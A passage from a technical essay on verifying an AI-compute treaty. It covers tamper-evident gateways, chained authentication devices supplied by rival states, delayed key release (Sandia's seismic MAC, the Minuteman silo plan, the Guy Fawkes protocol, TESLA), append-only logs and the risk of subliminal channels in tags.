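Even the small device cannot easily prove what firmware it runs. Hughes and colleagues planned to have it hash its own firmware and display the result, but rigged firmware could display the expected answer. They therefore proposed adding 32 switches so that an inspector could set a challenge number for the device to hash along with the firmware. Rigged firmware would need 137 gigabytes to store every possible answer. It could still keep a clean copy of the firmware in unused memory and hash that instead, so they also considered filling the empty space with pseudorandom numbers.

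Handing the device over after use is a stronger check, as Hughes and colleagues recommend for the Hash Box. If the inspectors supply it, the host can keep it and take it apart. This works because the Hash Box contains no secrets. A gateway or verify-only module would have to erase its keys first, and a rigged one could erase the evidence of rigging at the same time.

### Whether someone can extract the keys

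In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from commercial secure processors. A state that did the same to a gateway could sign any report, and the signature would look valid to T. Petrie and Aarne had already noted that Nvidia's Confidential Computing did not claim to resist sophisticated physical tampering. Nobody had publicly broken the current top-rated modules, but an older IBM model had been broken, and it was unclear how well any of them would resist an attack by a state.

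H has the best opportunity to break a gateway's seal, since the gateways stand in its own buildings. It could then sign low counts to hide a training run, or leak a key to disown its incriminating reports, as it could by making a chip reuse a one-time key. The treaty should therefore make H responsible for any gateway with a broken seal.

Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, rather than to be unbreakable. This standard suits gateways well if each one has its own key. Suppose H would have to falsify the reports of half its 584 racks to hide a run. If the seals reliably showed tampering, inspectors who examined ten racks at random would miss all the opened gateways only about once in a thousand visits. If H needed to falsify the reports of only one rack in twenty, the inspectors would miss them all about 60% of the time and would have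 to examine many more racks. Petrie and Aarne caution that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, and suggest combining several kinds.

An enclosure that wipes its keys when someone opens it gives stronger protection, but a false alarm would stop reports from every chip behind the gateway. Ansari similarly calls the enclosed processor a single point of failure because all the enforcement depends on it. A second gateway in each rack, from a different maker and with its own keys, would keep the reports coming if one failed. T could also require both signatures whenever both gateways were working, so that a forger would have to extract keys from two different designs.

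## Using each side's own device and releasing keys later

A gateway works only if both rivals trust the same sealed device, and a powerful device may take years to inspect. If each side supplies its own device, it needs to trust only that device. But if the devices compute only MACs, T needs their keys to check the tags, and anyone with the keys can forge tags. The parties can therefore release each key only after everyone has recorded the reports it authenticates.

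### How Sandia came to use separate devices

The MAC that Sandia devised in 1972 for seismic stations in the Soviet Union already involved releasing keys late. The United States would keep the key while the data came in and give it to the Soviet Union afterwards. Simmons explains that the Soviets could then recompute the tags and, if they matched, be satisfied that the Americans had not hidden messages in them. Until the key arrived, they had to take this on trust. The Americans could shorten the wait by using a new key for each block of data, in principle to the time of a signal's round trip by satellite.

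This reassured the host but did little for T, who had no record of which messages existed before the key was released. The designers considered having the host, the monitor and an arbiter each contribute a secret number to a combined key that none of them would know. The idea was logically sound, but someone would have had to build the device that held the combined key, and the others would have had to trust it. The designers chained three separate devices instead. Each party would build its own and could choose its algorithm. Today a Chinese device could use SM3, China's national hash standard, alongside an American one that uses SHA-256.

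*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) gives the general result. If the parties chain two or more "private authentication channels", each has to trust only the part it supplied. Making an undetectable forgery requires all of them to cooperate, and no party acting alone can reduce the others' confidence in the data. Simmons assumes that the sensor itself works, so the only way to cheat is to manipulate the data.

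In the version Simmons described a year earlier, each channel used public-key cryptography. Devices that compute only MACs also need late key release. A system from the 1970s combined both ideas.

### The missile silos

In 1978, according to Simmons's *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), the United States was considering how to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Trucks would move 100 missiles around the field, mixed with dummy loads. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) describes the sealed unit planned for each silo, which would detect whether a missile was present and answer Soviet queries. If more than 100 units reported a missile, the United States would have broken its promise.

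TRW, a defence contractor, designed the authentication for the NSA. According to Anderson and colleagues, a Russian device would encrypt each message and an American device would then encrypt the result. Once all interested parties had logged the message, each side would release its key to the other and to outside monitors such as the United Nations.

Encryption can serve as the tag here, because someone without the key could hardly produce a message that decrypts to the expected format. The Soviet device stopped the Americans from reporting a full silo as empty, and the American device stopped the Soviets from falsely claiming that there was a 101st missile. After the keys were released, anyone could have forged a message, but the forgery would not have been in the logs.

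RSA would have let outsiders check messages without being able to make them, but Anderson and colleagues write that the designers preferred the two-device method when they published it in 1983 for use with a test ban. Neither superpower would trust a device built by the other, because the builder of an RSA device might have kept a copy of its private key. The parties therefore needed two devices anyway, and once they had those and a log, public-key cryptography seemed to add little.

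It is less clear how long this preference lasted. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's 2020 security textbook, says the designers of the test-ban sensors used RSA, and the three chained channels Simmons described in 1987 also used public-key cryptography. The argument against RSA also leaves out a practical benefit, which is that T can check a signature years later without a log. The TRW method is useless to T unless someone kept reliable records at the time.

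The United States never moved its missiles around in this way, because of the cost according to Simmons. (A reader of ScienceBlogs doubts that the plan had much to do with the SALT II treaty, as Simmons remembered, since SALT II did not require cuts in Minuteman missiles.)

### One device from H and one from M

An AI server could carry two small tagging devices in the same way. H's device has a key k_H that M does not know, and M's device has a key k_M that H does not know. For report 57, the procedure would be as follows.

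1. The chip sends the report m to both devices.
2. H's device computes t_H = HMAC-SHA-256(k_H, m).
3. M's device computes t_M = HMAC-SHA-256(k_M, m ‖ t_H). This tag also covers H's tag, so M will notice if somebody alters t_H on its way out of the building.
4. The server sends m and both tags to H, M and T.

M's device must receive the report directly from the chip. If the report passed through H's device first, H could change the count before M's device tagged it. Like the treaty monitoring devices in Brotz's *CoCIM Data Authentication* (2019), each device should number its messages and destroy its key if somebody opens the device.

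With eight chips per server, the 42,000 chips in the running example would need 5,250 devices from each side. The tags would take up 2.7 megabytes a week.

Suppose H and M have each given T a hash of their key in advance, so that neither can later hand over a false key. In a dispute, both give T their keys. What T can conclude depends on who gains from the report.

| Valid tags | M presents a report that incriminates H | H presents a report that clears H |
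|---|---|---|
| Both | T can believe it, because M could not have made H's tag | T can believe it, because H could not have made M's tag |
| Only H's | T can probably believe it, because H had no reason to frame itself | It proves nothing, because H could have made it |
| Only M's | It proves nothing, because M could have made it | T can probably believe it, because M had no reason to clear H |

Because an accusation depends on H's tag and a defence depends on M's, each side has a reason to sabotage its own device. H could program its device to produce a bad tag whenever the count is high, and M could not tell, because checking H's tags requires k_H. If H waited until a dispute to hand over its key, M might discover only then that a year of incriminating reports was worthless. Regular key release would reveal a bad tag within days, while M can still demand an explanation.

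H and M can deceive T if they collude, since together they have both keys. Rivals might do this if both had broken the limit and neither wanted other states to know. T can protect itself by adding a third device with its own key. H and M could then still deceive uninvolved states, but not T. Simmons describes the monitor as being in the same position, because if everybody else conspires against it, it still knows which messages are genuine but cannot persuade outsiders.

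A third device also prevents H from escaping blame by publishing its own key. If there were only two devices, M could use the published key to make both tags, so H could claim that the evidence for any later accusation was forged. M would still lack T's key if there were three. The test-ban designers worried that a state might make a similar excuse by claiming that the official responsible for its key had defected and forged its messages. They wanted the sensor package to generate its keys only after both sides had sealed it, so that no official would know them.

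Fifty-one governments cannot each put a device in every server. The limit is probably three devices per server: one for H, one for M and one for a group of neutral states.

### The Guy Fawkes protocol

Anderson and colleagues used late disclosure to build a protocol that behaves much like a digital signature and needs only a hash function. The idea came from discussing how a modern Guy Fawkes could claim responsibility for blowing up Parliament without getting caught. He could send a newspaper a codeword in advance, but once he used it, anyone at the newspaper or listening on the telephone line could attach it to a different demand. In their protocol, the sender ties each codeword to one message before revealing it, and introduces the next codeword at the same time.

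Suppose everybody already has h(X_i), the hash of the sender's current secret codeword X_i. To authenticate the next message, m_(i+1), the sender picks a new random codeword X_(i+1) and publishes

Z_(i+1) = h(m_(i+1), h(X_(i+1)), X_i).

Once this value is on record, the sender reveals m_(i+1), h(X_(i+1)) and X_i.

For report 57, T already has h(X_56) from the week before. The chip publishes Z_57, waits until everyone has logged it, and then reveals the report, h(X_57) and X_56. T hashes X_56 and compares the result with last week's value. T then hashes the three revealed values together and compares the result with Z_57. If both match, the chip made the report, because nobody else knew X_56 when Z_57 was logged. M learns X_56 when everyone else does, which is too late to log a different Z_57.

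The log must accept only one value per chip for each report. Otherwise someone who had extracted X_56 from the chip could log two values, one for a low count and one for a high count, and later reveal whichever suited them.

The chip sends 96 bytes of authentication data per report and computes only a few hashes, whereas a plain Lamport signature reveals 256 secrets. But T has to learn the first value, h(X_0), separately. Anderson and colleagues suggest a conventional signature or a meeting, and the witnessed ceremony for enrolling signature keys would also work.

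The protocol can also protect H if somebody breaks the hash function. If codewords are 64 bytes long and hashes are 32 bytes, about 2^256 possible codewords share each hash, so an attacker who works backwards from h(X_56) will almost certainly find a different codeword from the chip's. The chip can then produce its own codeword, and the two together prove that somebody has broken the hash function. The discoveries announced in December 2026 make this protection worth the 32 extra bytes.

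### TESLA's chain of keys

In the Guy Fawkes protocol, a state that misses one week's disclosure cannot check the next report until it gets the missing hash from someone else. TESLA, which Adrian Perrig, Ran Canetti, Doug Tygar and Dawn Song published in 2000, tolerates such losses. They designed it for broadcasts, where a sender cannot share a separate key with every receiver. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, uses a version of TESLA to authenticate its signals.

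A device that reports weekly for five years needs 261 keys. It picks the last one, K_261, at random and hashes backwards:

K_260 = h(K_261), K_259 = h(K_260), and so on down to K_0 = h(K_1).

All parties record K_0 at the start. In week 57, the device derives a tagging key from K_57, using a separate hash so that no value serves two purposes, and tags the report with that key. The device releases K_57 later. T hashes K_57 once and compares the result with K_56, which it received the week before. If T missed some releases, it can keep hashing until it reaches a key it has. Nobody can compute K_58 from K_57, because that would mean running the hash function backwards.

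A receiver must reject any message that arrives after the sender may have released its key, so the receiver's clock has to agree roughly with the sender's. The receiver can trust the messages it accepts because it knows when they arrived. Someone who checks a message months after the key was released cannot tell whether its valid tag was made before or after the release. TESLA's designers offered a separate scheme based on signatures for users who need non-repudiation. Under a treaty, a log can also provide non-repudiation by showing T which messages arrived before the key was released.

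### A week with delayed key release

Suppose H's and M's devices each have their own chain of keys, and all parties have recorded both starting values. The timetable could be as follows.

1. On Monday, the server sends report 57 with both tags to H, M and T, and each of them records it. The log closes at midnight.
2. On Tuesday, the parties compare their records. If H's copy of the report differs from M's, they enter both versions in the log. They then combine all the week's entries in a Merkle tree, and everyone writes down the 32-byte root.
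3. On Wednesday at noon, H and M release their devices' keys for week 57. Everyone checks the keys against those of week 56 and then checks the tags.

If there are two versions of the report, the keys released on Wednesday will normally show which is genuine, because neither H nor M could have made the other's tag on a false version by Tuesday.

Suppose that on Thursday M tries to double the count. It has both keys, so it can compute two valid tags for the altered report. But T looks for that report in Monday's log and does not find it. H would fail in the same way if it tried to halve the count.

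| When a report first appears | Who could have made both tags | What it proves to T |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The two devices, or H and M together | That the devices tagged it, unless H and M colluded |
| Tuesday to Wednesday noon | The same | Nothing under the treaty, which needs a margin for late clocks and slow networks |
| After Wednesday noon | Anybody | Nothing |

M can check the tags from its own device at once, but it has to wait two days to check H's. The wait is two days because officials may have to telephone one another about a missing report. A shorter timetable is technically possible, since computers can exchange logs in seconds.

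T does not need to store the reports, because it can use the root from Tuesday to check a report that M shows it years later. M supplies the report, the tags, the released keys and one hash from each of the tree's 16 levels. The hashes add 512 bytes. Five years of roots take up about 8 kilobytes, so even a very small state could keep its own set.

### Secret messages in M's tags

H may object to having M's device in its servers, since the device could smuggle out secrets. Simmons discovered this danger in the silo plan. The Americans had to forward messages from a Soviet device, and each message was supposed to contain only one bit of information, indicating whether a silo held a missile. *Nuclear Command and Control* points out that ten more bits would have been enough to identify the silo. Simmons called such hidden routes subliminal channels.

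A 32-byte tag looks random to anyone without the key, so M's device could send 32 bytes of stolen data in its place. Across 42,000 reports, this would come to 1.3 megabytes a week, which is far too little for the weights of a large model but plenty for passwords and design details. Releasing the key lets H detect the substitution by recomputing each tag and checking whether it matches.

Late release alone would not stop a subtler version. If the device could choose a fresh key each week, it could try about a thousand keys until one produced a tag that began with the ten bits to be sent. H would later find that the key and tag matched. TESLA's chain prevents this because the starting value fixes every later key, and HMAC allows only one tag for a given key and message. The Guy Fawkes protocol lacks this protection because the device picks a new codeword every time.

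M's device could still signal by sending its tags early or late, so H should hold all outgoing messages and send them at fixed times. The device should also be connected only to a cable that carries the reports, so that it has access to much less information it could leak.

### Keeping a log that nobody can rewrite

Everything depends on T being able to find out what the parties had recorded by Monday night. The log has to be append-only, meaning that people can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones. The parties can make changes evident by linking each week's root to the one before. If R_57 is the root for week 57, they compute

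L_57 = h(L_56 ‖ R_57).

Changing a report from week 12 would change L_12 and every value after it, so anyone who had written down a later value would notice.

The chain does not stop a dishonest log keeper from keeping two complete logs and showing one to H and the other to T, so the parties have to compare their values directly before Wednesday. Web browsers rely on a similar arrangement, Certificate Transparency, in which public append-only logs record websites' certificates. Anderson and colleagues mention an older method by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who ran a timestamping service and published a hash in a newspaper advertisement each week. L_57 would fit in such an advertisement, and H would find it hard to alter every library's copy.

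It is better for each state to record the weekly value itself, because a single official log would be a tempting target. Sandia's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* raised a similar concern that the test ban's data centre could be a single point of failure. A state that joins the treaty later can ask H and M separately for the values, as it would for the list of enrolled keys.

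### Agreeing when the log has closed

Ordinary clock errors are harmless, because a quartz clock drifts by minutes a year and the timetable allows for more than a day of error. Deliberate errors are more dangerous. Suppose M's device releases its keys automatically at noon on Wednesday, and H feeds it a false time signal that makes it release the key for week 57 on Monday morning. H then has both keys before the log closes, so it can replace the genuine report with one that has a low count and two valid tags.

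M can prevent this by having its device wait for an authenticated message from M that the log for week 57 has closed. H can do the same with its own device. Either side can then release its key first, since neither can still add to the log. The parties do not need exact time. Anderson and colleagues cite a thesis by Birgit Pfitzmann which concludes that numbered rounds are enough for a signature scheme, provided everyone agrees on the numbering.

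H could also delay Monday's incriminating reports in its own network until the log has closed. Even genuine reports would then prove nothing. The treaty should treat a late report as a missing one, which H has to explain.

### When a party withholds its key

H can read its own reports on Monday, so it has until Wednesday to decide not to release the key. It might say that the device has failed. M has the same opportunity if a report would clear H of an accusation.

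With TESLA's chain, H cannot keep only K_57 secret, because if it releases K_58 a week later, everyone can hash K_58 to get K_57. H would have to withhold every later key as well and replace the device. To hide a large training run, it might have to do this in thousands of servers in the same week, and nobody would believe that so many devices had failed by chance. The treaty can also specify that T will hold an unexplained refusal to release a key against the party responsible.

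Some devices will fail by accident, so the parties may want a backup. Each could divide its last key, K_261, among three neutral states so that any two could reconstruct it. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes the usual method, in which each holder receives a point on a line that crosses an axis at the secret value. Two points determine the line, but a single point reveals nothing useful. Two dishonest holders could reconstruct the key and forge that device's future tags, but they would still need the other device's key to forge a whole report.

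### After the keys are public

Anderson and colleagues warn that once all the codewords are known, anyone can paste false text into a record of the exchange. They describe the result as weaker than a signature but stronger than ordinary symmetric authentication. T needs a trustworthy log entry as well as the report, so the report would no longer serve as evidence if the log were lost.

They offer two remedies. Each party can keep its last codeword secret and reveal it only to a judge, or a notary can sign a hash of the last codeword together with a transcript. Keeping the codeword secret works better for an exchange that has ended, such as a video conference, than for reports that continue for years. The notary acts as an arbiter and has to use signatures. For a treaty, keeping many copies of the log is simpler.

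Because delayed release relies on a log, it is worth using only for devices limited to HMAC and a chain of hashes, or as a second safeguard in case a signature scheme fails. A device that can compute hashes in updatable code can instead produce hash-based signatures, which need no deadline and no weekly cooperation between rivals.

### A chip that lies before the devices tag its report

Two devices that work correctly will still put valid tags on any false count they receive. H could alter the chip's firmware, or cut the cable between the chip and M's device and insert equipment that sends lower numbers.

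The test-ban designers put their seismometers in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete. Their problem was easier because the seismometers would probably have recorded any attempt to dig them out. A chip's counter cannot detect tampering in this way. The chip could tag its reports to M's device with a separate key, which would protect the reports on the cable. Protecting the count itself requires inspectors to examine the chips and their firmware, or a separate measurement such as the rack's power use.
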